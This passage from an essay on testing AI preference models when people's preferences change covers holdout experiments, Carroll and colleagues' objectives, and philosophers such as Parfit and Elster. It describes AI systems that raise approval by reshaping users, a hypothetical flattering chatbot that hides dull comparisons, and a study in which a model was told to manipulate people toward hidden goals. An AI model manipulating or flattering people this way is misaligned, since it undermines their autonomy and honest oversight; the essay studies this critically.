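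A listener using the podcast app might make 200 choices at two seconds each, and another 200 with as much time as she likes. The app builds one playlist from each set, and she later judges both without knowing which is which. If she judged only the playlist built from her rushed choices, the company couldn't tell whether a poor result came from the haste or from the app.

If she hates the hurried playlist and likes the other, the app has an important weakness, because real users are often in a hurry. If she likes both, the company learns only that the app can handle hurried choices. Nobody selected the mistakes in those choices to benefit the app, but a system optimized for approval may find the particular mistakes that raise its score, as the chatbot trained on simulated users did. The test also depends on the listener slowing down and judging the playlist as she would have without the rush.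 After six months of the app's influence, she may have no undistorted view to return to.

### No one left to compare

A widely used chatbot may have few unexposed people left, and those who have avoided it probably differ from its users in other ways. A company can avoid this problem by withholding the chatbot from a random group at launch. *The consumer welfare effects of online ads* describes how Facebook and other platforms withhold the changes they test from such a *holdout group* to measure the combined effect over a long period. Facebook has kept ads away from 0.5% of its users since 2013. These people still use Facebook, so comparing them with other users can measure the effect of the ads but not of Facebook itself.

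If nobody set a group aside, the company can give long-standing and new users the same choices and compare what they choose. Any difference may come from the earlier exposure. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes experiments at Google on a similar question, whether people who search the web gradually learn to ignore ads or to notice them. The comparison is convincing only if people were randomly assigned to start early, because early adopters of a podcast app may have had unusual tastes from the start. Carroll and colleagues suggest using later choices to estimate what someone preferred at the beginning, then simulating a different history from there, though the resulting baseline is only as good as the simulation.

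Influence can also spread from users to the people they are compared with. Suppose the old proxy would have agreed with 68% of the waiting group's choices if the app had never existed, but users recommended shows to friends in that group and raised the figure to 71%. The company would measure 8 points of influence on its users instead of the real 11. To keep most friends in the same group, the company could make whole towns start or wait together. However, 20 towns give a much less precise result than thousands of people assigned separately.

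People who have not yet joined an app may react differently to its predictions than its users do. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, study predictions that affect an app's existing users, all its potential users, or both. In the worst case, existing users make the predictions come true while the wider population makes them false. A proxy's high score among users would then be a poor guide to how it would perform with everyone else.

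### Slow effects, lost participants and the survey itself

An experiment can end before people have finished changing. Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015), in *Focus on the Long-Term*, warn that effects during an experiment don't always predict effects after users have adapted. In an experiment on how many ads people would tolerate, sensitivity to extra ads was three times as high over the full period as a month-long test would have suggested. Early effects can also shrink. In the study by Kirk and colleagues, people rated the warmer chatbots 11 points more engaging than the colder ones after the first conversation, but only 4 points more after the twentieth. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Measurements*, note that controlled trials of chatbots usually last only weeks. Records of ordinary use can cover much longer periods, but they can't establish what caused a change.

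Long experiments lose more participants, which can raise the score even if no one changes. Suppose 700 of 1,000 listeners agree with the proxy 80% of the time and the other 300 agree half the time, for an average of 71%. If those 300 get bored and delete the app, the average rises to 80%. Comparing the remaining users' choices with their own earlier ones would show that their rate of agreement hadn't changed.

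Drop-out also makes Shi and colleagues' overall finding, a 6.5-point rise in choosing an AI, less certain. If the share choosing an AI fell by about 4 points among the 1,558 people who enrolled but were not in the analysis, there was no overall rise. The researchers could settle this only by getting final answers from the people who left.

Survey questions can themselves change people. A listener who has just compared 100 pairs of podcasts may pay more attention to what she hears next, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that people may use a chatbot differently when they know researchers are recording them. Asking both groups the same questions on the same dates removes much of this problem, but not if the questions affect only users, for example by making them curious about history shows that the app then offers. The company can check for such effects by skipping the first survey for a random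 half of each group and comparing the two halves' later answers.

### Influence by teaching or by manipulation

Suppose the company avoids all these problems and establishes that its app caused the 8-point change. The app may have let listeners sample many kinds of show, so that some discovered a love of history. Or it may have hidden everything except history until they stopped asking for anything else. Either way, the scores could be the same in all four cells of the table, for users and for people still waiting.

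A longer experiment wouldn't settle the matter, because a taste acquired through good teaching can last as long as one acquired through manipulation. Comparing the app with a random recommender wouldn't settle it either, because that comparison measures only how much the app influences people. A music teacher whose pupils come to love Bach may have influenced them just as much as a record company that paid radio stations to play only Bach.

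## Which version of the person should the proxy match?

Alice has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse if she ever asks for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget all that and order her some fast food. A proxy can match the Alice who gave the first instruction or the Alice who gave the second, but not both. Carroll and colleagues, who use this example, add that an assistant trained to maximize her satisfaction may have soothed her worries about her health in the meantime, because that made her easier to satisfy.

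A randomized experiment could show that assistants like this one change people, but the developer would still have to choose which version of Alice to rely on for the correct answers, because the experiment can't settle that.

### Eight possible targets

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, each a rule for turning a person's changing judgments into a single standard for the system. Each could therefore also be the target of a validation test. As before, *R*θ is a step's reward by the standards of cognitive state θ, and π_noop is the policy of taking no action. The person is in state θ₀ at the start, θₜ at step *t* and θ_H at the end.

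| Objective | What the system maximizes, on average | Whose judgment counts | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | $\sum_t R_{\theta_t}$ | The person at each moment | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Final | $\sum_t R_{\theta_H}$ | The person at the end | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial | $\sum_t R_{\theta_0}$ | The person at the start | Can trap people as they were, or push them into a life they hate |
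| Natural-shift | $\sum_t \sum_\theta P(\theta_t = \theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})\, R_\theta$ | The person as she would have been without the system | Gives no credit for helping her improve on that |
| Constrained real-time | $\sum_t R_{\theta_t}$, using only policies that leave her preferences to develop as under π_noop | The person at each moment | Rules out good influence along with bad |
| Myopic | $R_{\theta_t}$ for the next step only | The person now | Overlooks later harm and makes the system less capable |
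| Privileged | $\sum_t R_{\theta^*}$ | One chosen version, θ\* | Somebody has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | No single total | Every version she could become | Often permits only inaction |

They worked out the best policy under each objective in five small examples. Every objective either led to influence they considered undesirable in at least one example or was too cautious to be of much use. They say these verdicts are their own and that readers may disagree.

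### Which answers a test would need

The real-time objective is the easiest to test against because it relies on responses people give while using the system, and companies already have these as clicks and ratings of single replies. The myopic objective needs the same data and differs only in how far ahead the system plans, so testers can't use an agreement score to distinguish the two.

To test against final preferences, a developer asks people to judge an interaction after it ends, for example by rating a whole conversation. This is easy for a single conversation, but an assistant that people use for years has no obvious end. In standard RLHF, the rater is also often a paid labeler, and a reply may affect a labeler differently from the user who asked for it.

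Initial preferences are easy to record at the start but hard to recover later. They also have to cover situations people haven't faced yet. L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some experiences, such as having a child, change what a person values in ways they can't assess in advance. A person's early answers about life after such a change are therefore partly guesses.

The natural-shift objective needs a waiting group like the podcast app's, which gives the baseline only as an average. The constrained objective needs both that group and the users' current answers, because the developer must also show that the system has no influence. No finite experiment can show that, because a small enough effect would go undetected.

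If the proxy should match one privileged version of a person, whether a company can test the match directly depends on which version it chooses. It could easily survey Alice when she is rested and sober, but not a version of her who knows everything.

ParetoUD requires judgments from every state a person could reach, including states she will never be in. Carroll and colleagues suggest getting these judgments from other people. If two people in the same cognitive state have the same preferences, someone who already lives on fast food can say what Alice would think if she did too. The developer would have to know which state each person is in and find people in every state. The closest attempt Carroll and colleagues know of is the simulated recommender study by Carroll, Dragan and colleagues.

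Many test sets fit none of the eight objectives neatly because they mix labels from new and long-term users, some tired and some rested. A proxy fitted to this mixture may match a version of the person who could never exist. If 700 of 1,000 labels come from long-term users, their preferences get 70% of the weight, even though nobody chose that weighting.

### Derek becomes a poet

Matching a person's initial preferences can be unsafe, even though a system seems to gain nothing by changing preferences if the new ones won't count. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In it, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He never gets around to it. His AI assistant could motivate him to become a poet, but he would hate being one.

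In their example, once Derek becomes a poet, he gives −10 points to each step he spends as a poet. Suppose the ambitious Derek, before becoming a poet, would give each of those steps +10, and both give 0 to any other step. The assistant persuades him to become a poet on the first of ten steps and encourages him through the other nine. This earns 90 points by his initial preferences, compared with 0 for doing nothing, but −90 by the preferences he has at each step.

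A proxy that always ranks encouragement above doing nothing would match 100% of the answers Derek gave before he started. It would also score 100% against the no-system baseline, because without the assistant he would have kept dreaming of poetry. If the developer asked him at every step, he would agree with the proxy only at the first, so the proxy would score 10%.

Final preferences give an odder result. The best policy encourages Derek at every step except the last. Stopping apparently lets his old ambition return, so he later approves of a period he hated. The proxy would score 0% if the developer asked him just before the encouragement stopped, and 100% if the developer asked him just after his ambition returned.

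In another of their examples, which they admit is less plausible, a man drinks one unit of water a day, wants to drink two and always falls one short of his goal. An assistant can get him to two by making him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three. This raises his score from −1 to a perfect 0 by his original standard, but his score is −5 by his new one, because he still falls short and now worries about it.

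Maximizing initial preferences can also do the opposite and keep a person's preferences from changing, which Carroll and colleagues call *reward lock-in*. They imagine a cooking game in which a robot helps a player who at first enjoys only delivering plates of soup. Each onion she puts in a pot makes her like that job more. A robot that maximizes her initial preferences has a reason to keep her away from her first onion, even when the onion would help them win. A robot that maximizes her preferences at each moment has a reason to keep her away from the plates instead, because each dish takes three onions and only one plate, which gives her more chances to enjoy adding onions than delivering plates.

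Updating the proxy with new labels may not undo lock-in, because someone a system has kept in one state may ask to stay there, as Bob did after he became a conspiracy theorist.

### Parfit on past and future desires

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit discusses a man who wanted to be a poet when he was young and no longer does. Many people would say his old desire gives him no reason to write poems now, yet they think it sensible to save money for desires they will have at 70. Parfit argues that anyone who counts future desires needs to explain why past ones don't count.

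Some past desires no longer apply once the person loses them, because they were what Parfit calls conditional on their own persistence. A woman who wants to swim when the moon rises, for example, probably wants to do so only if she still feels like it then. The young man, however, wanted to be a poet whether or not he would go on wanting it.

A developer could ask people which kind of desire they have. After Alice tells the assistant to refuse fast food, the developer could ask her whether the instruction still holds if she changes her mind. If she says no, her later request takes priority. If she says yes, her earlier and later preferences really do conflict, and she may hold the later one just as firmly.

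Parfit imagines such a conflict in the life of a young Russian nobleman who will one day inherit land and plans to give it to the peasants. He signs a document that only his wife can revoke, and makes her promise not to revoke it even if he asks her to later. In middle age he does ask, but his wife may feel that only the young man could release her from the promise, and that he no longer exists. An assistant that enforced Alice's first instruction would treat Alice as the wife treats her husband, and many people would object to software having that power.

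### A veto for every version

ParetoUD avoids choosing between versions of a person by letting each of them block a policy. A policy π is *unambiguously desirable* (the "UD" in the name) if every version she could become rates it at least as highly as inaction:

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta \in \Theta$$

Here *EU*θ(π) is the expected total reward of policy π by the standards of version θ. From the policies that pass, ParetoUD keeps the *Pareto efficient* ones, meaning that no other passing policy is better for one version and at least as good for all the rest. The rule never adds rewards across versions, so it doesn't need a common scale.

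The rule works well for Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor would be glad of either career after taking it up, and every version of Taylor agrees that staying stuck is worst. An assistant may therefore push Taylor toward either career, though the rule gives it no reason to prefer one.

A single dissenting version is enough to remove that permission. Derek the poet rates inaction above encouragement, so the assistant may not encourage him. Tired Diana hates her AI trainer's nudges, so the trainer may not nudge her, even though the energized Diana would thank it. A version can even block a policy that would never produce that version, if some other policy could. The more ways a system can change someone, the more versions have to agree. If ten versions each independently had a 90% chance of accepting a policy, all ten would accept it only 35% of the time.

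Inaction always passes, since no version of the person can rate it below inaction. This gives an advantage to whatever the developer counts as inaction. Take the reader who prefers clickbait while she trusts a news site and prefers ordinary news once she stops trusting it. If the developer counts showing ordinary news as inaction, the site can't switch to clickbait, because her disillusioned self would rate the change as worse. If the site has always shown clickbait and the developer counts that as inaction, it can't switch to ordinary news, because her trusting self would rate that change as worse.

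As a test target, ParetoUD resembles Bernheim and Rangel's rule of counting only preferences that no frame reverses. The developer can score the proxy where all versions of the person agree, but has no correct answer to compare it with where they disagree. A language tutor might have plenty of cases to score, because people are usually glad to know a language both before and after they learn it. A system that mainly affects people's tastes would have few. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if no action satisfies ParetoUD, developers should consider whether to build the system at all.

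Philosophers have proposed similar rules for *nudges*, which steer people's choices without forbidding any of them. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein argued in 2019 that a nudge is legitimate if people later judge that it made them better off. Richard Pettigrew replied in 2022 that a manipulative nudge could corrupt that judgment, and suggested requiring people's approval both before and after the nudge. ParetoUD extends his requirement to a long series of actions and to versions of the person who never come to exist.

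### Weighing one self against another

Pettigrew's broader theory, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), is that someone making a decision should take a weighted average of what her past, present and future selves value, so no single version of her has a veto. He calls her values at one time her *local utility* and the average, which should guide her choice, her *global utility*.

Suppose we give the ambitious Derek a weight of *w* and Derek the poet a weight of 1 − *w*. Each step he spends as a poet is then worth 10*w* − 10(1 − *w*) points, so encouraging him is better than doing nothing if *w* is more than half. If the poet hated each step twice as much, at −20 points, *w* would have to be more than two-thirds.

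As with Bob's total of +800, the result depends on a common scale that a reward model doesn't supply. If the poet answered more consistently than the ambitious Derek, the Bradley-Terry formula would put the poet's scores further apart, so they would count for more in the average even if he cared no more about the outcome.

A developer could avoid this problem by averaging agreement scores instead of points, but the weights would then matter even more. The proxy that favors encouragement always agrees with the ambitious Derek and never with the poet, so its weighted score equals *w*, the weight on the ambitious Derek, and whoever sets that weight decides whether the proxy passes.

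A person's weights may change along with their values. The ambitious Derek might give his own view 80% of the weight, while the poet might give that view only 30%. An assistant that asked for new weights at each step would persuade him to take up poetry and then to give it up. Carroll and colleagues raise this risk of inconsistent plans, and they also doubt that weights can be separated from preferences. Derek's wish to be a poet even if it makes him unhappy already seems to include a view about how much his later unhappiness matters.

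### Wanting only what is on offer

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster describes *adaptive preferences*, in which people stop wanting what they can't have without noticing why, like the fox in the fable that decides the grapes it can't reach are sour. He asks why a society should aim to satisfy people's wants if those wants have narrowed to what is available.

The same question applies to a proxy. Suppose a podcast app carries no drama, and a listener who used to love drama loses interest in the genre. The proxy predicts that she will prefer documentaries, and her answers confirm it. Recording her current or final preferences will not show that she lost interest in drama because the app didn't carry it.

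Adding drama to the app and asking the listener again a few months later might reveal whether she came to prefer documentaries because drama was missing. Elster points out that an adaptive preference tends to reverse when the missing option returns, while a preference that comes from experience usually doesn't. If she goes back to drama, her taste for documentaries was probably an adaptation. If she doesn't, the test is less informative, because she may have learned something about documentaries or formed a habit.

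Adaptive preferences are also a problem for the no-system baseline. People adapt to poverty, illness and dull jobs even without the system, so a proxy that matches what they would have wanted without it may match wants they lowered to fit their circumstances. Elster's suspicion of such wants is open to dispute. Donald Bruckner argues in *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009) that it can be rational to act on them, and someone who has made peace with a permanent disability may reasonably resent being told that her contentment doesn't count.

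### The impulsive self and the reflective self

Two versions of a person can also conflict within a single afternoon. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) gives the example of someone who wants calm music while she works but is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract her. In the model, her reflective side decides whether to accept a recommendation, and her impulsive side decides how long she listens, which is longer for the singer. The platform tries to maximize listening time. A proxy based on listening time would rank the singer first, even though she wanted calm music when she sat down to work.

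She can teach the platform otherwise by refusing the singer's songs, but that costs her something now, because she enjoys them a little. Let *r*_calm and *r*_singer be the value to her, on reflection, of each kind of recommendation. If other listeners' behavior leads the platform to favor the singer strongly, refusing is worthwhile only if she looks ahead by more than this number of recommendations:

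$$\frac{r_{\text{calm}}}{r_{\text{calm}} - r_{\text{singer}}}$$

With values of 10 and 8, she has to look five recommendations ahead. With 10 and 9, she has to look ten ahead, because she gains less from each song the platform gets right. If she is less patient than that, accepting the singer every time is her best choice by her own reckoning.

Shirali finds that a button for showing disinterest makes this easier, as long as pressing it takes the listener a little effort. Suppose the singer holds her attention twice as long as calm music does, and pressing the button counts as a loss of 1 point for her. With values of 10 and 8, she needs to look only 3.5 recommendations ahead instead of five.

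Listening records are therefore poor test data for either side of her, because a patient listener refuses songs she would have enjoyed and an impatient one accepts songs she wishes the platform had never offered. The button should produce better labels, because she no longer has to refuse a song to show that she doesn't want more like it. These results come from a mathematical model with only two kinds of content. The model also assumes that users know what each kind is worth to them and that the platform knows how users behave.

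Shirali treats the reflective side's interests as the true ones, and so makes that side the version of the person the proxy should match. That seems right for someone trying to work. But the same listener may want to hear the singer when she relaxes in the evening, so even her reflective preferences don't give the proxy one fixed ranking of songs.

### Better informed than anyone can be

Some philosophers ask about a person's *idealized preferences*, meaning what the person would want under ideal conditions. Roderick Firth (1952) and Richard Brandt (1959) described an *ideal observer*, who judges calmly and impartially with full knowledge of the facts. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposes that an AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be.

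An ideal Alice's preferences would make an attractive target, because she could not be misled about her health. But nobody can collect her answers. The alternative is to collect ordinary answers and correct them for people's mistakes, which requires knowing what the mistakes are. Carroll and colleagues note that researchers have proved that mistakes can't, in general, be identified from behavior alone. For example, a losing chess move doesn't show whether the player is weak and wants to win or is strong and wants to lose.

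There may also be no single set of idealized preferences to find. David Velleman points out in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (1988) that someone can present the same facts vividly in many ways, and that different presentations may produce different desires. David Sobel argues in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that no one can try every kind of life and then compare them, because some experiences rule out others. For example, someone who has lived in a big city can't find out what it is like to have known only a village.

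A developer can check whether the order in which people learn facts affects their preferences on a particular set of questions. Two groups could receive the same facts in different orders, with plenty of time to think, and then label the same pairs of responses. If the groups' majorities agree, the developer has a usable approximation of informed preferences for those pairs. If the majorities keep disagreeing on 20% of pairs, and chance doesn't explain the disagreement, every proxy will score 90% or less against at least one majority, and giving the groups more facts may not help.

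### When norms move and the proxy doesn't

The choice of target also affects how whole societies change. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model a population in which everyone has a personal assistant that learns from their past values. In the model, a person's values, her assistant's record of them and the norms that suit current conditions are all points in the same space, and the norms drift. At each step:

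- The assistant's record moves a fraction λ of the way toward the person's values.
- The person moves a fraction *w* of the way toward the norms, as she learns from experience.
- She also moves a fraction α of the way toward the assistant's record, because its advice reflects the values it has stored.

Tomašev and colleagues call α "alignment strength", but it measures the assistant's influence on the person. If the norms drift at a constant speed, a single user ends up behind them by

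$$\frac{\alpha + \lambda}{\lambda w} \text{ steps}$$

while her assistant ends up 1/λ steps behind her. The table uses the default values from their simulations, λ = 0.1 and *w* = 0.05.

| Assistant's influence (α) | How far the user is behind the norms | How far the assistant is behind the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 steps | 10 steps |
| 0.1 | 40 steps | 10 steps |
| 0.5 | 120 steps | 10 steps |

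A validation test compares the assistant's record with the user's current values, so it measures only the last column. It would give the same result for an assistant that doesn't influence her and one that leaves her six times as far behind.

People in the model may not notice the problem either. After an extreme shift in norms, a population with α = 0.1 recovered quickly, but one with α = 0.5 stayed far from the new norms. Its members kept using their assistants heavily because the assistants still matched them.

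Tomašev and colleagues connect this result to Pettigrew's theory. An assistant that learns only from the past gives all the weight to past selves and none to future ones. One remedy is to update the record faster. With λ = 0.5, a user whose assistant has an influence of 0.5 is 40 steps behind the norms instead of 120. But faster updating also moves the target toward her current preferences, which brings back the incentives to change them seen in Bob's case. The model leaves those incentives out because its assistants only follow their users and never gain by changing what they prefer.

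Another remedy is to weaken the assistant's influence whenever the user falls behind the norms. The developer would then have to know which values suit current conditions, and would in effect be choosing a privileged target for everyone. The model counts people as better off the closer they are to the norms. Tomašev and colleagues say this isn't an ethical claim, since resisting society is sometimes a moral duty. If norms were drifting toward cruelty, many of us would be grateful for an assistant that held people back from following them, but it would lower those people's scores in the model.

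In an extension of the model, norms also follow people's values. If institutions respond to those values as quickly as people respond to norms, then norms move at half the speed of outside change, such as new technology, when assistants have no influence. They move at a third of the speed of outside change when α = 0.1 and a seventh when α = 0.5. People without an assistant would still live among the slower norms, so comparing users with non-users would understate how much assistants had slowed the change in everyone's values.

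## Can we test how preferences were changed instead of whether they match?

A developer who can't decide which version of a person a proxy should match could instead test how the system changed the person. Suppose Rosa and Owen each spend eight weeks with a chatbot that teaches poetry. At the start, each picks the rhymed poem over free verse in 70% of pairs, but by the end each picks free verse in 70%. The company's proxy always ranks free verse higher, so its agreement with each of them rises from 30% to 70%.

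Rosa's chatbot is a good teacher. It reads free verse and rhymed poems with her, explains what a line break does, and tells her when a poem's words don't support her reading. Owen's chatbot is a flatterer. It tells him that only unusually perceptive readers enjoy free verse and that he is one of them. It praises whatever he says about free verse. For comparison, it picks the dullest rhymed poems it can find and doesn't tell him it has done so. If everyone responded as Rosa and Owen did, a randomized trial comparing each chatbot with a waiting group would find the same 40-point effect for both.

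*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) distinguishes rational persuasion from manipulation by the method used. Rational persuasion gives people facts and reasons they can examine and reject, while manipulation gets around their ability to reason. On this view, manipulation wrongs Owen even if he ends up no worse off.

How a preference was changed also affects which answers belong in a validation test. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that developers should ideally take account of legitimate changes in people's moral preferences and might want to ignore illegitimate ones, so they need to know what caused a change. Rosa's new choices are the right test data if her change is legitimate, but the company may have to score its proxy against Owen's old choices if his change is not.

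A system can also go wrong by preventing a change. In *The Value Change Problem* (2023), a series of online posts, Nora Ammann argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor block legitimate ones. A chatbot that flattered Owen for loving rhyme, for example, might keep him from discovering free verse.

### Limits on permitted influence

In *Constructive Alignment*, Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran propose judging a system by how a person's preferences develop over time. They describe four layers of preference: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to identity, and abstract values. Rosa may want an easy poem tonight, plan to finish an anthology by June, think of herself as a serious reader, and value learning. The layers can conflict, and each can change.

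Their model tracks the outside world *x*, the person's preferences θ and her beliefs *b*. At each step the system takes an action *a* within an interaction structure *m*, which covers how it presents information and asks for input:

$$(x_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1}, b_{t+1}) \sim P(\,\cdot \mid x_t, \theta_t, b_t, a_t, m_t)$$

The current state of all three, together with the action and the presentation, determines how likely each possible next state is. Separating beliefs from preferences lets a developer ask whether Owen's taste changed or whether he only came to believe that rhymed poems are dull.

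The system's goal is the person's well-being over the whole period, written *R*\*, which includes both how well her life goes and whether she gets what she wants. Nobody can observe *R*\*, so the system has to use an estimate, which it might raise by changing the person. Kanwal and Tran therefore allow it to pursue the estimate only within five limits, which they call *meta-preferences*.

| Limit | What it restricts | Does it separate the flatterer from the teacher? |
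|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Conflict between the layers, added up over time | No, since Owen's wants and self-image may fit together very well |
| Reflective endorsement | The person's dissatisfaction, at the end, with what happened | Only if Owen comes to regret it |
| Bounded influence | The distance between her preferences and those she would have had under a baseline policy | No, since both people moved equally far |
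| Epistemic integrity | Growth in factual errors that affect her preferences | Yes, if the flattery gives Owen false beliefs |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | Loss of future options when the system is unsure what she wants | Possibly, if Owen can no longer enjoy rhyme |

They write the first four as mathematical constraints and describe the last in words. For bounded influence, let π be the system's policy and π₀ the baseline. The distance at time *t* is

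$$\Delta(t) = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big)$$

where *d* measures how far apart the two average preference states are. The sum of these distances must stay below a budget *B*, and each one must stay below a cap, δ_max.

Suppose Rosa would have kept choosing free verse 30% of the time without the chatbot, but with it the share rises by five points a week for eight weeks. Her weekly distances from the baseline are then 5, 10 and so on up to 40, which total 180. Kanwal and Tran intend the cap to limit the speed of change, but as written it limits how far she is from the baseline in any one week. A chatbot that moved her the full 40 points in the first week and kept her there would meet the same cap, though its total would be 320.

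If Owen's taste changed at the same pace with both chatbots, any budget or cap that stopped the flatterer would also stop the teacher. Kanwal and Tran suggest that a human tutor might be the right baseline in education. That baseline would allow more change, but it would do so for both chatbots.

Testing for epistemic integrity works better because it examines what the chatbot led Owen to believe, so it would detect the false impression of rhymed poetry. But it would not detect a flattering chatbot that paired free verse with praise until Owen felt good whenever he read it, without giving him any false beliefs.

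The paper contains no experiment, and it leaves open how to measure conflict or distance, how much of each to tolerate, and which baseline to use. It also uses "meta-preference" for a rule that designers impose. Kanwal and Tran take the term from *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022), where it means a person's preference about her own preferences. For example, someone with racist instincts may wish she didn't have them. Franklin and colleagues add *preference-change preferences*, which are about how one's preferences form. Owen might be glad to love free verse and still object to anyone using flattery to change his taste. Another reader might want a tutor to change her taste as far and as fast as it can, but bounded influence would prevent that.

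### A standard for the role

Tan and colleagues argue that a system should meet standards appropriate to its role, negotiated by the people it affects, rather than match a person's preferences. They sketch a standard for a general-purpose assistant, which shouldn't assume it knows what the person wants or pretend that a hard choice has an obvious answer. It should let the person's values develop without manipulating or restricting them, and it should respect other people's interests.

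They argue that developers already do something like this without describing it that way. Labelers often judge whether a response is helpful, truthful or harmless, which is different from saying which response they would enjoy. The company could therefore use the same kind of validation test but show labelers a lesson and ask whether the chatbot taught it as a good tutor should. The agreement score would measure how often the proxy matches those judgments, and Owen's new taste in poetry would not affect them unless he was one of the labelers.

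The result then depends on who sets the standard. Suppose users say they would enjoy a chatbot that can generate copyrighted stories. A majority vote would allow it, so Tan and colleagues, who give this example, suggest that copyright holders might have a veto. Where the affected people haven't reached an agreement, a developer could use the norms they *would* agree on. This avoids much of the negotiation, but nobody can observe a hypothetical agreement, so the developer has to predict it, and that prediction is another proxy that needs testing.

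Their standard also doesn't define its hardest term, "normatively acceptable", which describes the ways an assistant may let a person's values change. They concede that it is not obvious how to separate legitimate changes from illegitimate ones. The paper is a philosophical argument and does not test these ideas on people.

### Four checks on the teacher and the flatterer

A developer could turn these ideas into checks on particular systems.

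One test is for the company to describe several teaching methods before the first lesson and ask each person which ones they would accept. Rosa and Owen would probably both accept explanation and honest criticism, and both reject praise that doesn't depend on what they say. The teacher would then pass and the flatterer would fail, based on answers that neither chatbot had a chance to influence. The descriptions have to be specific, because almost anyone would agree to "supportive encouragement". They also have to cover the whole course. If the company asked again before each lesson, the previous lessons might have changed Owen just enough for him to approve the next small change, and he could end up with preferences he would have rejected at the start.

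The company could also tell people how the change came about and then ask how they feel about it. Rosa would probably be content after reading the record of her lessons, but Owen might feel cheated after learning about the automatic praise and the dull poems. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with language models, includes later resentment and a feeling of having been "talked into" a moral position among its signs that an AI distorted someone's values. The person must explicitly connect the shift or the regret to the AI; otherwise, the study's instructions call for an answer of "no" or "unknown".

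That rule avoids blaming a chatbot for something a therapist did, but it detects only manipulation that people notice. If the record doesn't bother Owen and he says he loves free verse anyway, the flatterer passes. His approval may be weak evidence, since people in Wu's experiment readily explained choices they had never made.

A third check is whether the change survives contrary information and time away. The company gives both people the best rhymed poems it can find and a good essay in defense of rhyme, takes the chatbot away for a month, and then asks them to choose between new pairs of poems. Rosa should still enjoy free verse, while Owen may change his mind when he sees what the chatbot kept from him.

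But either result could be reversed. Rosa's taste might fade without practice, as a foreign language does, and Owen's might last because he joined a free-verse club whose members flatter him too. A change can last even when someone designed the conversation to produce it, as in the experiment by Teng and others.

The remaining check is whether the method depended on concealment. The company recruits new learners for each chatbot and tells a random half of them, before they begin, exactly how it will teach. The results might look like this:

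| | Free verse chosen after eight weeks, method hidden | Free verse chosen after eight weeks, method disclosed | Share of the effect that disclosure removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 70% | 68% | 5% |
| Flatterer | 70% | 40% | 75% |

Everyone starts at 30%, so the flatterer's effect is 40 percentage points when its method is hidden and 10 when people know about it. Disclosure removes three-quarters of the effect.

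This comes close to how Anthropic's constitution for Claude, its family of language models, describes deception, as an attempt to create false beliefs that people haven't consented to and wouldn't consent to if they understood what was happening. The experiment doesn't test for consent, but it shows what happens to the influence when people understand the method.

Some flattery works even on people who know it is flattery, and this check would miss it. Disclosure that sounds like a warning can also put people off good teaching. Some honest methods need a little concealment. A teacher may hide a poet's name so that fame doesn't sway the class, and the effect might disappear if she announced it. Her pupils would probably agree to the method in advance, so a developer should read this check alongside people's earlier answers.

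### Measuring the method and the effect separately

Counting the manipulative techniques in a chatbot's messages might let us skip these experiments if the count predicts who changes. Akbulut and colleagues tested whether it does. Across nine studies, 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India considered a question about public policy, finance or health. Some discussed it with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had instructions to use particular manipulative techniques in pursuit of a hidden goal. Others talked to the same model when it had a hidden goal but instructions not to deceive them or invent misinformation. A control group turned over information cards that also favored one side.

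The researchers recorded how often the model used manipulative techniques and separately measured changes in people's beliefs and behavior, including whether they would commit money. The frequency of the techniques did not consistently predict success. The number of compliments in Owen's lessons and the amount he changed would therefore be poor guides to each other. The results also differed between subjects and between countries, so a company can't assume that results from British investors apply to Indian patients.

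The study does not show how much of the change came from manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that people may also have responded to ordinary persuasion in the same conversation. Both versions of the model also had a hidden goal, so the experiment included no case like Rosa's teacher.

### The same problem one level up

The main objection to testing the process is that most of the checks still rely on people's answers. Owen's approval or disapproval of how his taste changed is also a preference, and it may be as unstable, constructed or manipulable as his preference among poems.

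His answer could depend on how the question is worded. He might approve if asked "Did the chatbot encourage you?" and object if asked "Did it praise you whatever you said?", even though both questions describe the same lessons. If he has never thought about how a tutor should change someone's taste, he has to work out a view on the spot.

The flattering chatbot can also change the standards Owen uses to judge it. Over eight weeks it might tell him that explaining a poem ruins it, that taste is purely a matter of feeling and that a true friend never criticizes. If the company then showed him the record, he would see eight weeks of loyal friendship. He would sincerely endorse how his taste had changed, because the chatbot would also have changed the standard by which he judges that change.

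The company could go one level higher and ask whether Owen approves of how he acquired that standard, but he would answer using the standards he has now. Adding more levels wouldn't solve this, because he would still be answering after eight weeks with the flatterer.

Asking what Owen would want under ideal conditions has the same problem. Franklin and colleagues point out that choosing calm reflection and full information as the ideal conditions already expresses a meta-preference. Some people feel that their true preferences emerge in emotional moments. If the chatbot has persuaded Owen of this, he will regard calm reflection as a bad test of what he really wants.

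Training on endorsement would make matters worse. If a company rewarded its chatbot whenever users approved of its methods, approval would become another proxy, and training would encourage the chatbot to change users so that they approve.

### Fanatics and yes-men

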